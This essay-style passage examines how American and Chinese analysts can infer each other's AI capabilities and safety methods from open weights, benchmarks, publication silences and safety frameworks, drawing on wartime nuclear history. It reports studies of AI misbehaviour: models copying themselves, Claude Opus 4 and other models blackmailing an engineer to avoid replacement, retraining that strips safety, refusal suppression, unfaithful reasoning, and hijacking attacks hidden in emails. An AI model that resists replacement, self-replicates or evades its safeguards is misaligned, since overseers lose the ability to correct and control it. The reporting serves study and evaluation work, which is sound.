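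Chinese researchers can download American open-weight models, and some have. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether a model could copy itself and start the copy running without human help. Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in nine. Ten trials are too few for a precise comparison. Llama was also not the best American model at the time, so the test established only a very low minimum for what American companies could do.

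Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a broader assessment in July 2025. It tested Chinese and American models for dangerous abilities in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI research without human control. The laboratory had written the underlying risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable danger. No model crossed a red line or the yellow line for hacking, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Concordia AI later began to track the risks of several dozen Chinese and foreign models on a public platform. The assessment and the platform measure danger more than national rank, so they don't give a lag in months.

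The Chinese benchmarking group SuperCLUE compares the two countries' models using tests in Chinese. By its figures, the gap between the best foreign and Chinese models shrank from about 30 percent in May 2023 to about 1 percent in August 2024, then grew to about 15 percent after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The report that the gap had widened again is somewhat credible because a Chinese group had little reason to exaggerate the American lead.

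Chinese developers routinely test American models to provide comparisons for their technical reports. Z.ai's claim about Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and DeepSeek's claim about GPT-5.4 both came from such comparisons. These tests probably understate the American lead, for the reasons that CAISI's results suggest.

A Chinese analyst may learn more from CAISI. Its public assessment of GLM-5.2 also gives scores for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected defenders of computer networks. With its outer safeguards turned off, Mythos Preview scored 80 percent on PortBench and 57 percent on ExploitBench.

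## What stays unpublished, and what silence shows

A downloadable model shows the minimum its developer can do, but the developer may be able to do much more. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, and said it had deliberately limited the model's hacking ability. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and a similar version without the limits scored 90.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The public model therefore failed about twice as many tasks as one Moonshot already had, so even a perfect test of the downloaded model would have underestimated what the company could do.

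Developers hold back mainly by keeping a model private, releasing it late, selling access without publishing the weights, or removing an ability before release.

### Models the public never gets

Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive security work. In CAISI's published scores, it beat GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, by only 2 points at rewriting programs but by 16 at attacking a browser's code engine. The models on sale therefore set a lower bound on American AI's abilities that was nearly right for ordinary programming but much too low for hacking.

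Outsiders know less about the unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro than about Mythos Preview. They have only the score that Moonshot chose to publish, which nobody has verified. A company that claims to have a stronger model in reserve gets credit for both skill and restraint, so the claim is only a signal in Jervis's sense. Other developers presumably have models about which they have published nothing.

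### Late releases

Some delays in publishing weights are short and have an obvious purpose. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Tencent launched its Hy4 model on 4 November and promised to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests, according to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*.

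Labs can also delay papers. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had begun holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before publishing them. DeepMind's researchers had been among the most open in the industry, and Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, had greatly helped its rivals.

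A delayed release still gives a valid lower bound on a developer's ability, but an older one. At the American frontier's pace in the six months to February 2026, a model released six months after its developer finished it would understate the developer's current ability by about 200 points on CAISI's scale. At the faster pace of the following spring, the error would have been much larger.

### Missing weights

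Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and kept the weights private. The company says the model has 2.4 trillion weights, of which 71 billion are active for each token, and that it scored 75.7 on coding tests, against 75.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* notes that nobody had independently verified the scores. Because the weights are private, outsiders can't count them to check the model's size, and they can test the model only through Alibaba's own service.

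The smaller Qwen4 models that Alibaba has promised to publish will show only the minimum the company can do, and a lower minimum than the flagship would have shown.

Alibaba had usually kept its Max models closed, so with Qwen4-Max it was returning to its earlier practice after a single exception, not turning sharply towards secrecy. The exception was Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, the first model in that class whose weights the company promised to publish, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026).

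### Abilities removed before release

In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that the latest models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were weaker at offensive hacking and better at defense. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

A company that runs a closed model can block dangerous requests on its own servers, but a company that releases the weights can't do this for copies other people run, and anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Kimi K3 barely refused even without such training. According to NIST's summary of the British and American tests in July, K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write attack code. Removing the dangerous ability itself is therefore more promising for an open-weight developer.

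Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. Tencent trained Hy4 on finding and fixing flaws but excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and probing them for weaknesses. Alibaba also filtered its training data.

The filtering only partly worked, at least for Moonshot, whose K3.1 Pro still beat K3 on the company's test. Much of hacking is ordinary programming applied to someone else's software, so a model that codes well will keep some ability to attack. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect". People who download the weights could also train the model on hacking material. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much ability this would restore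 in K3.1 Pro, and a foreign government would learn more from such a test than from the score of the model as released.

The cuts make it harder to compare the two countries. Distillation from Claude was already one possible explanation for K3's weak hacking in July. Now a Chinese model's lag in hacking may also partly reflect what its developer chose to leave out. If that lag grows in 2027 while the lag in general programming stays the same, deliberate removal would be a likelier cause than a loss of skill.

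### Military work

Neither government publishes much about the AI its armed forces and intelligence services use. Outsiders can learn little about these systems from commercial releases, because a military can train an ordinary model further on secret data and connect it to secret equipment. The resulting system may be much better than the public model at one task but no better at anything else.

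Some military work does reach the open literature. *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (The Diplomat, 2024) describes November 2024 reports that China's People's Liberation Army had begun using a version of Meta's Llama. Those reports were based largely on papers published by Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy. The best-known paper described an experimental tool for handling intelligence, which was far from a system in service.

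The Diplomat took Chinese army researchers' choice of Llama, an American model, as a sign that China thought it was far behind. This is weak evidence, because Llama was free and well documented, and a few researchers at one academy don't speak for the whole army. Weeks later, a preview of DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 52.5 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems, against 44.6 percent for OpenAI's equivalent, so judging Chinese AI by what those researchers had downloaded would have been a mistake.

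### The physicists who stopped publishing

*Silence*, the absence of a publication that an observer had good reason to expect, can itself be evidence. The best-known example comes from nuclear physics.

In January 1939 physicists in America learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, a process called *fission*. If each split released neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a *chain reaction*, and a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, campaigned to keep the crucial measurements from Nazi Germany. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed the campaign from private letters and interviews.

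Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He considered publication basic to science and a chain reaction unlikely. In March, after both men's experiments showed that fission releases neutrons, Fermi agreed to delay the Columbia papers because most of his colleagues wanted to.

Szilard's group then proposed a wider pact to laboratories in Britain, France and Denmark. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Two leading British physicists promised their support, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. An American news release had also wrongly suggested that the main result was already public.

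On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began to support research.

Szilard tried again in 1940. He asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay his own paper on nuclear reactors. Then he asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague sided with Szilard and the result stayed secret. German physicists later measured carbon, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

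The last push towards secrecy came from a letter in the *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940, in which two Berkeley physicists reported making a new element, neptunium, from uranium. They hadn't noticed that this was the first step towards plutonium, a possible bomb material. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had by then begun asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee he chaired. The committee mailed the papers round for comment, let the harmless ones through and held back the rest. Breit said he expected to publish these eventually with their original dates, so that the authors would not lose credit.

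Within weeks American journals had stopped printing sensitive work on fission. The physicists did this themselves, and the government's only part was an admiral's suggestion, at a meeting in April, that they censor themselves if they thought it necessary. When Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium soon afterwards, it sent the *Physical Review* two letters, but the details did not appear until after the war, according to Inference (2021).

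### Flerov's letter

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak that uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own. By 1942 Flerov was a lieutenant in the Soviet air force. He got hold of recent foreign journals and found that the articles on nuclear physics had disappeared, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Nobody in America had responded to his discovery either. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart the Soviet nuclear research that had stopped when Germany invaded.

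Flerov was right, and only a specialist could have noticed the gap, because a general reader would not have known which papers to expect. But he was also lucky with his timing. When American physicists went quiet in the summer of 1940, they were censoring themselves because they worried about Germany. The government's uranium committee was nearly inactive, and there was no serious American bomb project. Had Flerov studied the journals that autumn, he would have found much the same gap, drawn the same conclusion, and been wrong, because Roosevelt approved serious work on a bomb only in October 1941.

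The gap also had innocent explanations. Many American physicists had moved to other war work, and the *Physical Review* shrank from two issues a month to one for lack of publishable research, according to Time. The pact between Stalin and Hitler might also explain why Americans did not respond to Flerov's discovery, as a post by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books suggests. Soviet physicists stopped publishing on fission too, in 1941, because they had been assigned other work. An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have inferred a secret Soviet bomb project months before Stalin ordered one.

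It's not clear how much Flerov's letter achieved, as The New York Review of Books noted in a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. Moscow already had far better evidence. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway said a Soviet spy in London had passed on a secret British report concluding that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. The report reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote, as the German army was approaching the city. Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin signed an order on 28 September 1942 to study the bomb, after receiving separate information about German work.

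The spy's report described how a bomb might work and roughly how long it would take to build, while the silence only suggested that someone was hiding something. Soviet physicists had also learned more from a published paper than from the silence. In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, published a method for calculating how much material a chain reaction needs, though he later said he had wondered whether he should. Two Soviet physicists used it to estimate that 10 kilograms could be enough for a bomb.

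### How much silence should change an estimate

The strength of silence as evidence depends on how often people go quiet when they have nothing to hide. The rule is:

probability of a secret advance after silence = (*p* × *a*) / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

*p* is the probability the observer assigned to a secret advance before considering the silence, *a* is the probability of silence if there is an advance, and *b* is the probability of silence if there isn't. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

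Suppose 10 of 100 laboratories have made a secret advance, so *p* is 10 percent. Eight of those 10 go quiet (*a* = 80 percent). So do 27 of the other 90 (*b* = 30 percent), because they are short of money, protecting a product or between projects. Eight of the 35 quiet laboratories therefore have a secret advance. An observer who sees a laboratory go quiet should raise the probability that it has made one from 10 percent to about 23 percent, which means it is still more likely to have no secret advance.

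If a law then stops nearly everyone from publishing, all 10 laboratories with an advance go silent, and so do about 95 percent of the others. The probability that a silent laboratory has an advance is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.855), or about 10 percent, so the observer has learned almost nothing from the silence.

| Situation | Silent if there is a secret advance | Silent if there is none | Probability after silence |
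|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone in the field publishes | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Some laboratories go quiet for ordinary reasons | 80% | 30% | 23% |
| A law silences nearly everyone | 100% | 95% | 10% |
| The organisation never publishes | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Fission research before the war was close to the first row, so it was striking when publication stopped. Military laboratories are in the last row, so an army's silence about a new AI system is no reason to think that it has one or that it doesn't.

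Continued publication is evidence that a laboratory has no secret advance. In the example with 35 quiet laboratories, the other 65 keep publishing, and only two of them have a secret advance. If a laboratory publishes as before, the observer should therefore lower the estimated chance that it has one from 10 percent to about 3 percent.

An observer can easily misjudge the evidence when several laboratories stop publishing at once. Suppose the observer suspects a secret national project that would draw on three companies, and all three stop publishing. If each company decided independently, with the same 80 percent chance of stopping if the project exists and 30 percent if it doesn't, the probability of a project would rise from 10 percent to about 68 percent. But if a new rule required all three to stop, their silence is only one piece of evidence, and the probability is close to 10 percent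 again.

### Why AI developers go quiet

An analyst can estimate *b* for an AI company from its publication record. OpenAI declined to give the size, architecture or training data of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety, and the leading American companies have rarely described their best models in detail since. A Chinese analyst therefore learns nothing from another American system card that omits these details. DeepSeek has regularly published its methods and weights, so an analyst would learn more if it stopped without explanation. For Alibaba's Max models, *b* is high because Alibaba normally kept them closed.

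The reason for a silence matters as much as its rarity, and each reason usually leaves other traces.

| Reason for going quiet | What else an outsider would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Protecting a product | The company still sells the model and may publish smaller ones |
| Shortage of computing power | Slow service, usage limits, and a delay that ends when chips arrive |
| Regulation | Several companies change course at about the same time, on the same subject, and cite risk |
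| Secret state work | Papers stop on one subject but continue on related ones, well-known researchers stop publishing, and no product appears |
| A disappointing model | The company skips a release, and its next model is no better than its rivals' |

Work most often stays unpublished for commercial reasons. In *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, a *Financial Times* commentary from March 2025, Yoon predicted that Chinese companies might one day have to restrict access to protect their intellectual property and earn money, as American ones do. Alibaba's decision to sell Qwen4-Max and give away smaller models fits that prediction, though it could also be an attempt to stay within the proposed export rules.

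A shortage of computing power can look like secrecy to observers abroad. In 2025 DeepSeek postponed a model launch to avoid the kind of slowdowns that Moonshot's customers were complaining about, according to a report cited in Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. An American analyst who took the delay as a sign of a hidden breakthrough would have misread a weakness in DeepSeek's computing capacity.

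The ministry's proposal doesn't fully explain the cuts to hacking ability that Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba announced in autumn 2026, all within about a month of it. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro only about a week after the proposal, which is hardly enough time to filter the training data for a model of that size, train it and compare it with an unfiltered version. Moonshot must have started earlier. It may have known that rules were coming, since Chinese ministries often consult companies first, or it may have reacted to the summer's hacking incidents or to the British and American report on K3. A company could also have seen a reason for caution in Xi Jinping's July speech, which praised open source but warned about how fast AI was advancing, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reported.

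So far, these cuts don't resemble the silence of 1940. The companies launched their models, sold access and explained what they had removed, while Breit's committee worked by private letter. An analyst looking for secret state work in either country should pay more attention to people and subjects than to missing weights. If a dozen well-known specialists in one technique stopped publishing, and their employers had no new product to protect, that would be closer to what Flerov saw.

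A government that knows about Flerov can hide secret work by asking its best-known researchers to keep publishing harmless papers while they do something else. The Soviet air force could similarly make a few bombers look like many. Breit's committee also let harmless papers through, though probably out of fairness to the authors. Continued publication is therefore weaker evidence that a government has nothing to hide if that government suspects a rival is counting its papers.

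## What published work shows about a rival's safety methods

Research papers are good evidence of which safety methods a rival's researchers know, and downloaded weights are good evidence of which ones they built into a particular model. Neither reveals much about which methods the company uses when it runs that model for customers.

In early 2025 Anthropic published a method called *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its researchers wrote rules about what a model may discuss, had a model generate example conversations from the rules, and used the examples to train separate programs that filter customers' requests and the model's answers. In automated tests the filters cut the success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, and raised running costs by about 24 percent. A Chinese engineer can read the paper and build similar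 filters. But Anthropic's filters are not part of the model's weights, and only Anthropic knows which version it is running today.

In their peer-reviewed paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated it much higher when DeepSeek's service also screened the conversations. Anyone can download the model and check its rating without the screening, but outsiders can't see how the service screens conversations now.

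### What Chinese institutions publish

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have kept developing their July 2025 risk framework, which sets red and yellow lines. Concordia ran the biology and chemistry tests for the laboratory's first accompanying report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The report cites Anthropic documents, Google's Gemini 2.5 report, and Inspect, free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI used Inspect to test GLM-5.2, so government-backed testers in Shanghai and Washington drew on the same British software.

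*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates the laboratory's report with 17 harder hacking scenarios and a method that sets attackers against defenders to patch software flaws automatically. In July 2026 the two organisations issued version 2.0 of the framework, with red lines for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, mass manipulation, and *loss of control*, in which people can no longer restrain an AI system. That month, Concordia AI launched the second version of its public risk-monitoring platform as several models crossed a key threshold, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

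In November 2026 Concordia and Z.ai published a companion for models with downloadable weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort models into three zones:

- In the green zone the developer can release the weights, because the risk stays acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards.
- In the yellow zone the developer should release the model in stages, or only to approved users.
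- In the red zone the developer should hold the model back.

Under the framework, a developer places a model by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it could do after a skilled team retrained it, and how well society could cope with the harm. The framework has no formula for combining these judgments, and the writers accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. They argue that a given ability should count as dangerous sooner in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor users or withdraw it. They also want developers to attack their own safeguards before release by retraining the model as a criminal might.

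The framework is strong evidence that its writers know American companies' safety methods, including the weak points. It cites OpenAI's study of worst-case risks from open-weight models, Anthropic's research on filtering training data, and Meta's safety framework. It rates filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences, but warns that a filtered model can still use such material if someone supplies it in a prompt.

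One of the studies on filtering that Tse and colleagues cite is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute. Stephen Casper also gave Tse and colleagues feedback on their draft. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba may have taken the idea of filtering from Western papers, though it is simple enough that they could have thought of it themselves.

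The framework is much weaker evidence of what Z.ai does. Three of its eight contributors work there, but a recommendation in a framework doesn't prove that the company follows it. Its one example of Z.ai's practice is the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and the source is Z.ai's own post on X. According to the post, selected security firms tested the model first, then Z.ai opened access more widely, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. This account is fairly believable because the security firms could contradict it, but the post doesn't reveal what the tests found or what result would have stopped the release.

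A foreign reader who saw only this framework might also wrongly conclude that Chinese researchers ignore loss of control. Tse and colleagues omit it because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes the danger worse, and version 2.0 of the main framework sets red lines for it. But Chinese institutions differ on how urgent it is. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the danger but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought loss of control was unlikely to happen soon.

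Other Chinese publications range widely:

- The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences worked on a set of tests for frontier risks, which Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, describe.
- A standards body published a 90-page report on AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. It listed 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.
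- Researchers have written about safer models for designing proteins and about measuring whether an AI agent might copy itself, as AI Safety in China noted.

In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier model safety over the previous six months. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them. The papers covered topics such as making models forget dangerous knowledge and testing whether they seek power. Concordia has since released a 2026 edition. Surveys like these show which safety problems Chinese researchers study, but not how many of their methods reach Chinese products.

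Some Chinese findings are unflattering, as the Soviet complaints about computers were. The think tank that ranked loss of control low also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against hacking misuse. Some of this work appears in English in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* translates part of a 2025 report by CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry. CAICT tested 15 models and found that every one made things up more than 10 percent of the time. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that the academy was inviting Chinese companies to register for a new round of tests.

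### What a Chinese reader learns from American system cards

American companies publish more about the safety of particular models, including some embarrassing results. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a fictional test in which the model, acting as an office assistant, learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail him in 84 percent of runs. Anthropic had little to gain by inventing such a result, so a Chinese analyst can take it as good evidence that the problem was real and that the company had looked for it.

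A month later Anthropic published a study that put 16 models from several developers into similar situations, and it released the code, so a Chinese laboratory can also reuse the test. DeepSeek's R1 attempted blackmail in 79 percent of runs, and several American models did so at least as often. The failure was therefore not limited to one company or country, and a Chinese developer learned about its own model from an American publication.

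System cards are less informative about how a company runs its models. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it was using filters against requests for help with weapons and had more than 100 security measures, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A Chinese reader learns which measures Anthropic considers useful but can't check whether staff follow them. Anthropic also has good reason not to publish details that would help a thief.

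Companies also publish frameworks describing what they promise to do if a model becomes dangerous. By December 2025, 12 developers had published one, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). These documents typically set thresholds for dangerous abilities, name the protections each threshold triggers, and say when the company would pause. Outsiders can grade the promises, but they can't tell whether a company keeps them until a model reaches a threshold.

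### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's refusals, its resistance to hijacking or its hacking ability. CAISI measured all three from the downloaded weights in July 2026.

| What CAISI tested | GLM-5.2's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even with a public jailbreak | Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed |
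| Ten long tasks that required building an attack on a software flaw | Refused none | American models ran with their companies' filters on |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered many | American models answered fewer, other Chinese models more |
| Hijacking with publicly known attacks | Never hijacked | – |
| Hijacking with attacks tailored to the model | Resisted for a while | Outlasted other open-weight models but not closed American ones |

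In a *hijacking* attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI assistant will read, such as an email, and the assistant obeys them instead of its user. CAISI built a simulated office and hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. It also used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks on each model. The automated test covered one malicious task delivered by one route, with five runs, so its ranking is tentative. GLM-5.2 still did well for a model whose developer, Z.ai, had reported nothing on the subject. Anyone relying on Z.ai's documents would probably have underestimated its work on hijacking.

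The hacking results are harder to interpret. All 30 requests in the refusal test stated a malicious purpose, but the ten long tasks did not. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on a request's wording than on the user's goal. Z.ai may have failed to train it for long tasks, or may have chosen to allow them because security professionals build attacks to prove that a flaw is serious. Outsiders can't tell from the weights which is true. They also can't tell whether Z.ai taught the model every refusal it makes, since the web contains a lot of text by other chatbots, including refusals.

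The biology comparison favours the American models. CAISI tested them with the filters ordinary customers encounter and tested GLM-5.2 without filters, because people who download it get none. This is a sensible way to compare risks to the public, but it can't show whether American developers are better at safety training, since their filters may have stopped many of the questions. CAISI also graded how fully the models answered, not whether the answers were correct.

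These results don't cover Z.ai's own service, where the company may filter customers' requests as Anthropic does. They also understate what someone could do with the model after retraining it not to refuse.

Weights can also reveal training that a developer would rather not discuss. In CAISI's 2025 tests, Kimi K2 Thinking echoed about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. English-only testing would have missed most of this, and it could also miss differences in safety refusals, which may vary by language too.

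### Research on the other country's open models

Western safety researchers often experiment on Chinese models because many have open weights, which let researchers examine and alter the models' internal activity. In a 2024 study, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the internal activity of 13 open-weight chat models on harmful requests with their activity on harmless ones. The models included Chinese families such as Qwen and Yi and American ones such as Llama. In every model, refusal depended largely on a single pattern of activity. Suppressing it made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This meant that safety training in both countries was shallow in the same way.

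In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained several models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. In another study, Anthropic researchers put hints into questions and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hints they used. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39 percent of the time. R1 suited the experiment because it shows its reasoning in full.

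Chinese researchers have also studied American models, as in Fudan's test of whether Llama could copy itself. In *Shadow Alignment* (2023), a team from Fudan, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara, showed that a small amount of retraining could undo the safety training of open models. They tested Meta's Llama 2 as well as Chinese models from Baichuan and the Shanghai laboratory.

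Open-weight models reveal more about Chinese safety methods than about American ones. The best Chinese open-weight models are close to the best Chinese models of any kind, so Americans can learn about safety work at the top of Chinese industry by studying Kimi K3. Chinese researchers can't learn about the safeguards in Claude or GPT by studying Llama.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the United States' largest foreign partner, although American researchers still do most of their safety work without foreign co-authors. Researchers who write a paper together see parts of each other's methods that readers don't, including the experiments that failed.

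### The nuclear locks

In the early 1960s the United States publicised a safety method for nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it. American officials worried that a rogue officer, or an ally with American weapons on its soil, might set off a nuclear bomb without permission. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the military to fit nuclear weapons in Europe with *permissive action links*, locks that kept a weapon from arming until someone entered the right code. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the idea at an arms-control conference in Michigan, and by most accounts he meant the Soviets to hear about it.

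*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines when the United States shared nuclear safety technology and when it held back. The United States gained from locks on Soviet nuclear weapons because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and a Soviet engineer who heard about a coded switch could design one. Later locks were built deep into a weapon's electronics, so explaining them properly meant discussing the weapon's design, and passing on the skill required scientists from both countries to work together. The United States refused China's request for help with locks in the 1990s. After 2001 it gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its weapons, but not the locks themselves.

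McNaughton's audience learned that the Americans had the idea and said they were using it. They couldn't inspect a bomb to see whether it had a lock, or know how soldiers handled the codes. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept a similar code on those missiles set to all zeros until 1977, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it. If Blair was right, a Soviet analyst who knew the full design of the code system would still have overestimated how well it protected the missiles.

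Some AI safety methods can be separated from the model they were developed for. For example, a developer can add Anthropic's style of filter to any model without learning how Claude works. Other methods are harder to separate from a model's abilities. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training strengthens the kind they prefer. It makes models less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes them much better at following instructions, and so more useful to a business or an army.

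### Which safety work rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues examined four kinds of safety work that rivals might do together and asked whether each could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors see other equipment, or a partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat | Lower |
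| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend the standard to suit themselves | Lower |
| Infrastructure | Testing software, or a shared computing centre | A partner tampers with it or uses it for other work | Higher |
| Evaluations | Joint tests for dangerous abilities | The tests reveal secrets or ways to make a model stronger | Higher |

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification as easier because the parties confirm a claim that one of them has already made. For example, they might check a developer's statement that it used a particular data collection, rather than ask what data it used. The Open Skies Treaty worked on a similar principle. Its members let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. To guard against hidden flaws in verification tools, the researchers suggest developing the tools in public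 and paying people who find weaknesses.

Protocols are even easier to discuss, because they mostly record what everyone already knows. There are precedents for such cooperation. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in a 2024 interim survey of the science of AI safety, and the expert panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still included a Chinese nominee. But if a protocol contains only shared knowledge, neither side learns much about the other's methods. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that governments and companies have often used international standards to favour their own products.

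Joint evaluations are more sensitive because testers try to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and a trick like that is as useful to a rival's developers as to its testers. A good test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge might have to draw on secrets about a country's own defences.

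The ranking is open to doubt because Bucknall and colleagues assessed the risks of cooperation and left the benefits for later work. Evaluations could be the better choice if they prevent more harm. Research on verification may also be easy to share because it commits nobody to anything. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre would be much harder to agree on than writing a paper about how inspections might work.

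An American sceptic could object that making a model safer also makes it more usable. An army won't trust an AI assistant that obeys instructions hidden in an enemy's email, so research on preventing hijacking would help the Chinese military as well as Chinese office workers. This objection is strong for hijacking but weak for something like a shared definition of an AI incident. It also applies to the research American companies publish, which Chinese developers already read.

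Publishing a paper, unlike working together, gives a rival no access to the writer's computers and so no opportunity for sabotage, but the writer can't choose who reads it. CAISI struck a compromise with its assessment of GLM-5.2, publishing the results and a general description of each safety test but keeping its biology questions and hijacking attacks private. Z.ai's engineers could learn that their model answered too many sensitive biology questions, but they couldn't train their next model on CAISI's questions.

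## Whether seeing a rival's progress slows a race or speeds it up

A government that tests its rival's AI may relax if the AI is weaker than it feared, or hurry if the AI is closer to its own than it expected. The physicist Niels Bohr argued in the 1940s that openness calms rivals. In some mathematical models of technology races developed since then, disaster becomes more likely as competitors learn more about each other.

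### Bohr's open world

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned in England that the British and Americans were building an atomic bomb. He spent the rest of the war urging their leaders to discuss control of the bomb with their allies before anyone used it. Bohr (1950), in *Open Letter to the United Nations*, made public long extracts from the private memoranda he had written for them. His argument went roughly like this:

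1. Countries start secret weapons programmes because they fear being left behind.
2. Secrecy stops each country from learning what the others are doing, which increases distrust.
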